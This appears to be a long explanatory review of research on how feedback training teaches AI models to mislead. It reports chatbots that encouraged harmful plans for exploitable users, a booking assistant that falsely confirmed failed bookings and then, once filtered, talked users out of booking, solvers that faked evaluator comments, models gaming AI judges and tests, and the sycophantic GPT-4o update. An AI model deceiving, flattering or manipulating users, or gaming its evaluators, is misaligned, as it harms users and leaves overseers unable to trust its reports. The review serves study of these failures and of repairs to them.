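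An unintended habit can therefore depend on something as arbitrary as a colour. If developers tested the chatbot only with users who never mention red, they would find little wrong with it, for the same reason that an audit of short tasks misses faking on long ones.

### Adding safety data

One attempted repair mixed examples of good and bad behaviour from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. This is probably because the safety examples came from other kinds of conversation, while exploitable users kept rewarding the same replies.

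Adding safety data improved some of the chatbot's scores on standard benchmarks, although the chatbot still encouraged users' harmful plans. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, which check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question, or its opinion of a piece of work, to suit the user. A third test measured how often the model completed sentences with toxic language. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and there was no difference when only 2% of therapy users were exploitable.

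The benchmarks missed the behaviour because their questions were too unlike the conversations in which the chatbot misled people. The behaviour carried over from the training conversations to new topics and sometimes to other settings. A chatbot trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tried it as a booking assistant. Developers who used the benchmarks for the last step of the correction loop would have believed that the safety data had worked.

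### Four filters

The other repair was a filter. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, read the conversations and could veto any that it judged harmful, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried four versions:

- A general prompt asked whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, and training left out the conversations that failed.
- A longer prompt asked the same question but supplied written principles to judge by.
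- A third prompt asked for a harm score from 1 to 5, and training left out anything above 2.
- The general prompt was used again, but vetoed conversations became thumbs-down examples.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. The harm score and the thumbs-down examples each had advantages, but using both did not provide the advantages of each.

In therapy talk and political questions, GPT-4o-mini removed most of the conversations it should have, and those that passed were much less harmful than the chatbot's typical output. Yet the chatbot still learned to produce harmful replies consistently, apparently because it learned from borderline cases and then produced more harmful replies than they contained. Catching every blatant case may therefore not be enough if training still rewards the mildest version of a behaviour.

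In action advice and booking assistance, harmful behaviour remained common in the conversations that passed the filter, because the filter model, GPT-4o-mini, often failed to recognise subtle persuasion.

### The booking assistant after filtering

Without a filter, the booking assistant mostly learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. With a filter, it stopped claiming this and learned to talk users out of booking. For example, it might ask a user who wanted to fly to New York whether they were sure about going in such weather. Users who give up on a trip have no reason to ask whether the booking tool was working.

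This is a clear case of relocation, and the new behaviour is arguably worse for iterative deployment than the old one. As Williams and colleagues point out, users would probably discover a false booking sooner or later. A traveller who decided to stay at home probably won't complain, as one without a ticket would. But some of this steering had already appeared without the filter. The researchers also compared separate training runs, rather than repairing the feedback and retraining an assistant that had already learned to lie.

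The result is more worrying because the filter, GPT-4o-mini, had the information it needed. The failed tool call was in its input. According to its instructions, the user couldn't see the call, and hiding an error was an example of deception. Williams and colleagues had expected this to be enough.

GPT-4o-mini also took the measurements in these experiments, including how often the assistant steered users away from booking. It could evidently identify steering when measuring, even though it let steering through as a filter. This is probably because the measuring prompt was specifically about steering, while the filter prompt was about harm in general. If so, a filter prompt that mentioned steering might have caught much of it. The assistant could still have used its third trick, ignoring the error and continuing to ask for travel details.

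A filter also leaves the users' ratings as they were. Suppose that 160 booking conversations divide as follows:

| What the assistant does | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the booking succeeded | 20 | 8 |
| Talks the user out of booking | 20 | 6 |
| Reports the error | 120 | 3 |

Without a filter, the ten best-rated conversations probably all contain false claims. If a filter removes those, the ten best-rated probably all involve steering. The ten worst-rated are honest reports either way, so training discourages honesty. Using the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples would discourage false claims more strongly, but the thumbs-down examples would still include honest reports.

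### Was there any reasoning to read?

Pessimists sometimes argue that unintentional deception is hard to catch because a model that misleads out of habit has no plan for a monitor to find in its written reasoning, as there might be if the model misled deliberately.

Williams and colleagues tested this with a therapy chatbot trained with users, 10% of whom were exploitable. They told it to reason in a private scratchpad before replying, which it hadn't done in training. Ordinary instructions produced vague reasoning, so they used a prompt they call very extreme, in which they repeatedly asked the chatbot why it wanted what it wanted.

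In nearly all of the scratchpads, the chatbot justified the harmful advice as good for the user, often while planning to manipulate that user. For one drug user, it planned to endorse his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". When the researchers changed only his character traits, it reasoned its way to sound advice. In a few scratchpads, it didn't mention the user's welfare and gave motives such as keeping control over the person.

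Reasoning rarely changed the outcome. In one test, according to the user's notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill him, but the chatbot advised against it in only one of 20 attempts. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning, in which people can find elaborate arguments for something they already want to do.

So monitors had a scratchpad to read, but it wasn't always useful. In therapy talk, a monitor would hardly have needed it, because the advice itself was so bad. The booking assistant is a better test, and the researchers published an example from before and after filtering. Before filtering, the assistant planned to reply without mentioning the error, reasoning that mentioning it wouldn't help. A monitor could easily catch that. After filtering, the assistant didn't mention the error in its scratchpad. It noted that the user was worried about monkeys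 in Bali and planned to suggest other travel dates. A monitor would have to compare the scratchpad with the tool's output to notice that the error had been left out.

These are single examples, and adding a scratchpad also stopped the unfiltered assistant from inventing booking details. Still, the examples suggest that a repair can remove the clue from the reasoning along with the behaviour it targets.

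### Do these models still count as intentless?

Training certainly selected the behaviour because it earned approval. It is harder to establish whether the models also represented the aim of misleading. The targeting of gullible users doesn't establish this, because the colour experiment shows that training can produce the same pattern from any feature that happens to predict approval. The scratchpads that mention a user's dependence as a reason for the advice are better evidence of an aim. But the chatbot wrote them only after training, in response to a prompt that demanded motives, so it may have made up a motive to fit what it was going to do anyway. Williams and colleagues don't consider the scratchpads conclusive.

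Ward and colleagues' behavioural test would help here. Researchers could tell the booking assistant that the user already knows about the failed booking and see whether it still talks about the weather.

On present evidence, the booking assistant is a reasonably good example of deception without intent, while the therapy chatbot is a doubtful one. Even the booking assistant is a problem for the optimists, because training still produced misleading behaviour despite the repaired feedback, apparently without the model planning it.

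### Rating advice after seeing where it led

The filters changed which conversations were used for training but gave users no more information for their ratings. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead changed what people know when they give a rating.

Their main experiment used a shopping assistant that could see a table of features for three products. The customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about everything else. The customer needed a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and could buy one product or none. The true value of the decision was −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, the value was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid. Someone who paid $1,250 when a suitable television was available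 for $1,000 would score 0.8.

A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. It gave ordinary feedback as soon as the conversation ended, and hindsight feedback after the researchers had shown it how the purchase turned out. They trained separate assistants on the two kinds of feedback.

When Llama 2 was trained as the assistant with the most common RLHF method, ordinary feedback produced almost perfect customer satisfaction (0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1), but the average true value was −0.71, which is worse than if customers had bought nothing. Hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the true value to 0.18.

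Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of assistant, this time based on Llama 3, with 200 people recruited online. The participants chose which questions to ask, read replies the assistants had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
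| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost the same straight after the conversation, but their ratings differed clearly once they knew what they had bought. Developers who collected only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer either assistant.

### Satisfied customers and misleading language

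In *Machine Bullshit*, the same team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what the assistants trained on immediate feedback told customers. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. Training greatly increased the share of replies that earned the top satisfaction rating, to more than 80%, but the assistants also made far more false or unsupported claims about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted.

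| What the assistant's table showed about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant's claims diverged from its internal beliefs, which the researchers estimated from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, so it doesn't seem to have become confused about the products. This result is more informative than the failed probe for sophistry, but it doesn't show strategic deception, because a model can have information that contradicts its claim without aiming to mislead anyone.

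Training also made the assistant more likely to palter, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an investment adviser palters by mentioning a fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. Before RLHF, each instance of paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the value of the customer's decision, after controlling for other kinds of misleading language. After RLHF, the drop was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for unverified claims. A filter that looks only for false statements would miss this most harmful behaviour, just as a filter against lying missed the remark about New York's weather.

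The figures for paltering are less certain than those for false claims, because human judges barely agreed on which replies contained paltering. False claims are much easier to identify, since each claim can be compared with a product table.

### How much hindsight is enough?

Liang and colleagues also work out what hindsight can guarantee. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of each step relative to the one before it, and let N be the number of later steps that the evaluator sees. When the evaluator compares two AI models by the outcomes seen so far, the estimated difference in value can be wrong by at most

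γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards at a single step. This is simply the largest difference that could arise after the evaluator stops looking. With γ = 0.9, an evaluator who sees only the first step could miss up to 90% of the largest possible difference. Ten more steps reduce this to about 31%, and fifty more to about 0.5%.

A faulty television reveals itself within days, so little hindsight is needed. With leaded petrol, Wentworth's example, evaluators would have needed decades of it.

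Simulation can shorten the wait, at the risk of getting the outcome wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that some error is tolerable because the simulation doesn't include what the assistant said. If the assistant convinces a customer to expect an 8K screen, that doesn't make the simulated product have one. When they replaced the large simulator with the assistant's own much smaller model, the true value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But shopping is easy to simulate because the product table already contains the answer. Simulating the effects of medical advice would be much harder.

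Some of the difference between the two kinds of training showed up on benchmarks. On one test of false statements, question-answering accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after training on hindsight feedback. Scores on a sycophancy measure barely changed, which matches what Williams and colleagues found with such tests.

Hindsight feedback may also have a gap like the one in the booking assistant example. In the study with people, buyers learned whether the product met their needs, but those who bought nothing got no further information. If training feedback follows the same rule, an assistant could talk a customer out of a good purchase without the customer ever learning that it was good. The researchers also tried a version that revealed everything, which would close this gap, but in real life people seldom learn about the products they didn't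 buy.

### Giving the evaluator a critic

When evaluators can't wait to see the outcome, AI models can help them find faults immediately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes AI-written criticism as a natural way to help human raters, and debate as an extension of it. The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues tested giving this kind of help to an AI evaluator during training.

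Without the critic, the model began adding comments to its solutions that looked like the evaluator's own. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. In other wrong solutions, the model used an authoritative tone or claimed that the problem was flawed. The evaluator's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

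With the critic, the model didn't develop the impersonation, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. This is good evidence for the optimists, because the improvement largely held as training continued against the better evaluation.

Several details make it less reassuring:

- One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but the critic earned more when the evaluator rejected a solution. Early in training it often conceded, and by the end it rarely did.
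- When the researchers weakened the evaluator by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the evaluator more accurate again.
- A critic that stayed fixed while the solver trained did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse.

The fixed-critic result matters most for iterative deployment because a typical repair also stays unchanged once developers install it. If the result holds more widely, a critic needs to keep improving as the model it criticises improves. However, the result comes from preliminary runs, so it is only suggestive.

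Kenton and colleagues also tried two repairs that did not use a critic. When they asked the solver to number its steps, accuracy was lower and soon fell further. When they showed the evaluator two solutions side by side, the solver misled it even faster. Comparing solutions apparently does not give an evaluator the information it lacks.

Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won by making spurious objections. They suspect that the problems were too easy, since the solver and the evaluator could handle most of them before training.

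Even with a critic, evaluators mostly err by accepting wrong answers, the kind of error that training exploits. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which didn't retrain the models, this kind made up at least 70% of the evaluators' errors in 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats.

### Forbidding a behaviour or informing the evaluator

Filtering requires someone to identify each trick in advance, while giving customers more information can counter several tricks at once. A customer who learns that the television isn't 8K will mark down the assistant whether it lied about the resolution, hinted at 8K or changed the subject. Information can also raise an honest assistant's rating, which filtering doesn't do. A customer who would have been annoyed to hear that no product was suitable may be grateful after seeing what the alternatives were like.

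The experiments fit this account but don't prove it, because filtering and hindsight feedback were tested in different settings, with different simulated users and measures of harm. Williams and colleagues could have tested it by showing the booking users the tool's error message before asking for a rating. If Lang and colleagues are right, false claims of success would no longer have earned good ratings, and a user who could see the error would probably also have recognised talk about the weather as an evasion.

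Giving evaluators more information would help less with the therapy chatbot, because its exploitable users wanted encouragement and many already knew that gambling or drugs were harming them. It would also help less with people who want a chatbot to agree with their politics. The opening section's test, whether evaluators would still approve after learning what was hidden, distinguishes these cases from those where the evaluator lacked information and would lower the rating. If the rating wouldn't fall, the developers want something different from what the user wants, and they need either a rule against the behaviour or a different evaluator.

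Most products need both kinds of repair. A rule against false claims of success is easy to add and worth having, even if the assistant learns another misleading behaviour, because someone wrongly told that their ticket is booked can be left stranded. But developers shouldn't treat a drop in false claims as evidence that users are getting what they asked for. In the booking example, they could count how many people who wanted a ticket got one.

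### What simulated users leave out

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their experiment were unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. The aim was to show that these behaviours can emerge, so the results don't show how often they would in a real product. The researchers also chose the 2% share of exploitable users, and the real share could be higher or lower.

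The simulated users also had no memory. Each conversation lasted one or two turns, and no user came back later to complain about a missing ticket. Real users would, and developers would usually notice the fault through those complaints. The experiment therefore can't show how long false bookings would continue in a real product. It may be more realistic about steering, because people who gave up on a trip would have little to complain about.

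The simulated shoppers were also unrealistic in that they always learned how the purchase turned out and took it into account. A real customer might blame the manufacturer or never leave a rating. The study with 200 people partly addresses this concern, since participants lowered their ratings sharply when they learned what they had bought. But they only rated assistants that had already finished training, so the study doesn't show what an assistant would learn from ratings that real people gave in hindsight.

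Training on real people would be expensive and would expose some of them to a chatbot that was learning to encourage addiction. Williams and colleagues mention ethical problems as one reason they didn't try it. Companies that train on their customers' ratings take a similar risk, as sycophancy in released products has shown.

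## Measurements of the effect of more optimisation

Pessimists predict that misleading behaviour grows as developers optimise harder. To test this, researchers must optimise a model by different amounts and know the true quality of its output each time. Collecting that many careful human judgements would be very expensive, so most studies estimate true quality with a substitute, such as a large reward model or a score not used in training.

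### True reward rises, then falls

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels and optimised a language model against each proxy. As optimisation increased, the true reward first rose with the proxy reward, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. They call this *overoptimisation*.

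Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model had moved from its starting point. Each output has one probability under the optimised model and another under the starting model. The *KL divergence* is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, taken over the optimised model's outputs. It behaves roughly like a squared distance, so they used its square root, d.

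They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. If the starting model's true reward counts as zero, these curves fit the results:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the true reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it bend downwards sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. Proxies with more parameters or more training data gave a higher true reward and less overoptimisation.

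### What a better reward model changes

As a made-up example of how a repair changes the best-of-n curve, suppose that α is 1 and a better reward model halves β from 0.25 to 0.125.

| Distance d | True reward, original reward model | True reward, better reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (peak) | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 (peak) |
| 6 | −3 | 1.5 |
| 8 | −8 | 0 |

The repair doubles the peak and the distance at which it occurs, but true reward still declines after that.

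How much the remaining decline matters depends on how far developers optimise. In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n and d is its square root, so reaching d = 2 takes about 150 samples per question and reaching d = 4 takes about 24 million. With the better reward model, the decline would begin only after more samples than anyone would pay for. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from where the last one ended. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

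On the other hand, a better reward model can postpone the decline much further in reinforcement learning. That curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α at 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 2.7 to about 20. Larger reward models mainly lowered β in these experiments, which is encouraging. However, the example relies on the formula holding over a wide range.

More data of the same kind helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward training can gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K. The gain grows roughly as

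√min(log M, K)

so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Their experiments, in which a model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, fit this pattern closely. However, the proof assumes that developers choose the comparisons without knowing anything about which answers are good. Developers who collect comparisons from their newest model are choosing them partly on the basis of what earlier feedback taught it, so the limit need not apply to them.

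Overoptimisation doesn't require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences. Such training is known to favour long answers, but correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### Do more capable models exploit more?

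Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the capability of the system being trained. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. With five of the nine rewards, true reward fell as models grew larger. In four of those five cases it fell abruptly, which they call a phase transition.

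In one traffic task, models controlled cars joining a motorway. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy reward was average speed. Small models let the cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger models stopped the cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the average commute got longer because the stopped cars never arrived.

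A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have had no warning of this sudden change. It happened because a larger model found a different strategy, so its cause differs from that of the sudden changes that the detection threshold predicts.

Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes by comparing a new model's actions with those of a trusted smaller one. Every detector they tested scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

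These results are weaker evidence about deception than they might seem. The flawed rewards were formulas, so no evaluator formed a false belief, and anyone watching the traffic would notice a car that never moves. Some of the "true" rewards are also debatable. In the insulin task, the larger model reduced the patient's health risk more than the smaller one did, but Pan and colleagues counted the larger model as worse because the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money.

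Other evidence on capability is mixed:

- Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same amount of overoptimisation, though two sizes can't establish a trend.
- *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained models of up to 14 billion parameters in simple grid worlds. The visible reward rose without an improvement in a hidden safety score, and larger models didn't change this.
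- *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding models visible tests and then ran hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two, but even the strongest still had one.
- *EvilGenie* (2025) found less cheating on coding tests among newer and more capable Anthropic reasoning models.

The coding results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, who trained every model against the same flawed reward. The coding benchmarks, by contrast, tested finished models, whose developers may have already trained them not to cheat. Stronger models can also pass more tests honestly, so they have less to gain from cheating. *EvilGenie* found far more cheating on problems where honest work was less likely to pass because the tests rejected some acceptable solutions.

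### Retraining the reward model each round

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of iteration. If developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each, the true reward should be βd log k higher than after a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds and that the distances can be added together.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round that covers a distance of 7.4 brings the true reward back to zero. Four rounds covering the same total distance would end with a true reward of about 5.1. Using k rounds multiplies the peak true reward and the distance at which it occurs by k. This result is very optimistic, and Gao and colleagues warn that it can hold only up to some number of rounds.

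Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran the most direct test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). They trained a 410-million-parameter language model for four rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, treated as the truth, labelled them. They then trained a new proxy reward model on those labels and used it to train the language model. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

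Iteration reduced overoptimisation considerably. In the first round, true reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 (d ≈ 14). In the fourth round, it was still above zero at such distances with every tested method of combining the feedback. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

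Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. Restarting from the original language model each round, and training it with the improved reward model, also worked best. When training instead continued from the latest model, that model overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Continued training had made its outputs less varied, so later rounds had a narrower range of outputs to learn from.

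This qualifies the optimists' case, because a developer who finds a fault will often want to fix the existing model. In these experiments it was safer to repair the evaluation and retrain from a version that had never learned the fault. Retraining takes more computing power and discards anything useful the model learned in the meantime.

A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cites these results as showing that gains from iteration "inherently diminish", but four rounds with small models can't establish that. The results also don't refute Gao and colleagues' formula, because the most successful version restarted each round, so its distances did not accumulate. However, the results show no sign that gains keep growing with the number of rounds.

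### Repairing particular faults during training

Developers can also try to identify what the reward model wrongly rewards and penalise it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automated this for counselling replies and short stories. Every five training steps, a language model read 32 recent outputs with their scores and could propose one new penalty for a suspicious pattern. Another model then checked every output for the penalised patterns.

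Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" regardless of the prompt. The reward model's scores kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks fell.

| | Reward model alone: peak → end | With penalties: peak → end |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling benchmark | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| Story benchmark | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

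As in the worked example, the repair raised the peak and reduced the later decline without removing it. The most common habits persisted at low rates, so their penalties had to be kept. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the counselling reward model on the faults they had found. Training on this improved reward model alone still led to reward hacking, but adding penalties again gave better results. These findings favour continued monitoring over even a well-informed single repair.

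Repairing a reward works particularly well when the reward is mostly right. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) reused the tasks of Pan and colleagues. In each round they compared the newest system's behaviour with a reference system's and corrected the reward mainly where it had been too high. This method consistently matched or beat the alternatives they tried and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, the simulated evaluator judged behaviour by the true reward, so it could recognise the faults.

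Developers can also overestimate how well they have repaired an evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted the instructions of an AI judge of software projects until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a 15-case subset. The judge agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54 cases, which implies about 41% agreement on the 39 cases not used for tuning.

### Convincing an AI judge

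An AI judge that reads written solutions is more like a human evaluator than a formula is, because a good explanation can lead it to accept a wrong answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school-level arithmetic problems and rewarded them when an AI judge rated the answer correct. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the right answer, and it stayed the same throughout training.

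The table shows what happened to a model with 1.5 billion parameters under three judges from the same family.

| Size of judge (parameters) | False positive rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

The strongest judge prevented the loss of accuracy, but training the model against it still more than doubled its false positive rate. The judge accepted one solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded the same model for right answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, so it could have improved with a better reward.

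Wang also examined whether the speed of this exploitation depends on the quality of the judge or on the gap between the judge and the model in training, which Kenton and colleagues had emphasised. If it depends on the gap, developers using iterative deployment must improve their evaluators every time they improve their models, but a good evaluator should remain useful for longer if it depends on the judge's own quality.

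In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts. But there were only 12 combinations of judge and model, too few to separate the explanations statistically. In all but one, the judge was at least as large as the model, so the results provide little evidence about models larger than their judges. Size is also an unreliable guide to a judge's quality, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different families differed widely in how badly they were fooled.

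### Which results carry over to people

Most of these studies measured how training exploits a reward model or a formula, so they do not necessarily show that deception grows with optimisation. People can often see this kind of exploitation. For example, a reader who gets several stories about galaxies will notice the repetition. Pan and colleagues point out that when Stiennon and colleagues optimised their summariser too hard, people judged the summaries to be worse. In such cases human approval falls along with true quality, which alerts the developers to the problem.

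Gao and colleagues recognise this limit. Their labels were correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out labellers who choose what only appears to be good, as in their example of the grasping hand. A developer therefore can't use the positions of their peaks to predict when a chatbot will start to mislead its users. Iteration succeeded in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues because it brought the proxy closer to labels that were always right. That result doesn't carry over directly to human labellers either, because they can all miss the same errors.

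Suppose an evaluator's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing outputs with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for error. If quality and error have the same spread, outputs that score 2 points above average are on average only 1 point better in quality, and those that score 4 points above average are only 2 points better. The gap between score and quality grows with optimisation, whether the evaluator is a reward model or a person.

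In this simple case, however, true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their experiments mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. People can also misjudge unfamiliar work, but they can look things up, ask for help or say they don't know, so their judgement needn't fail at the same point or in the same way.

The AI judges provide more direct evidence about persuasion, though still not about whether people are persuaded. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points after training on a flawed reward, while its answers became longer and gained citations and legal jargon. Such answers might impress a client, but the paper measured style and accuracy, not what readers believed.

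Wen and colleagues measured what people believed, but only before and after training, so their study can't show whether the false positive rate rose steadily, levelled off or jumped. To find out, someone would need to save the model at several stages of training and have people judge each version without knowing which it was.

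## Observations of deployed models

Released models have real users and a history, which experiments lack. When hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, some may notice a fault that every test missed, and later models show whether it comes back. But nobody has a set of correct answers for those conversations, so the evidence consists of incidents, votes and measurements that developers mostly make themselves.

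### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT when an update made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

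OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The post doesn't describe a training run without the new signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed. Williams and colleagues had already found in simulation that training on user approval produced similar behaviour.

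Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations found little wrong, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was not fully independent of training, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just begun to use as a reward signal. A model trained to get good ratings will tend to get them in a test as well. The testers applied a standard that the new signal didn't include, so their vague unease was better evidence than the favourable A/B results.

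The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the fault clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The flattering GPT-4o update is probably the optimists' best case among released products, but the circumstances made the fault easier to notice and correct. The flattery showed in single replies, an enormous number of people saw them, and OpenAI had an earlier version to restore. The change was also sudden. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if the flattery had increased gradually over all five, users would have had less to compare it with.

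Restoring the old version removed the behaviour but didn't fix the evaluation that had let it through. To fix that, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let problems such as deception block a release even when the numbers look good, and to give testers' impressions more weight. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This approach resembles the hindsight feedback that worked for the shopping assistants, though a chatbot's developers can't look up how things turned out for a user.

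GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning before it answers, so there was no stated aim to find. The model apparently learned the behaviour because it won approval, and nothing published suggests that the model planned it. Intentless deception is therefore the most natural reading, at least for users who came to believe that a bad plan was good, since users who enjoyed the praise without believing it weren't deceived.

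### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI next trained against sycophancy directly. It scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040.

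A good score is ambiguous when training has optimised for it, but OpenAI also randomly sampled replies from early use of the fast version. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users, compared with a 64% fall in the score on the fixed test. The improvement was no smaller in real use, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned to handle the test conversations.

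GPT-5 may still flatter people in ways that OpenAI's scoring doesn't count as sycophancy, because both measurements presumably rely on a similar definition. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, grants that subtler flattery is a big improvement on the obvious kind, but warns that training against one misaligned behaviour teaches a model to keep people from noticing it. The published scores can't rule out that training shifted the flattery into less noticeable forms instead of removing it.

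*Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's announcement that it was making GPT-5 warmer because users had also complained that it was too formal. According to the announcement, the model would add touches such as "Good question", and internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The poster was already complaining that "Great question!" was appearing in replies where it hadn't before. Whether that counts as flattery depends on the definition, but the change shows that the demand which produced the original fault had not gone away.

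The new tests also left out some related problems, including emotional dependency. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI described emotional dependency as hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. OpenAI had built a test for it by October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes work with more than 170 mental health experts that reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

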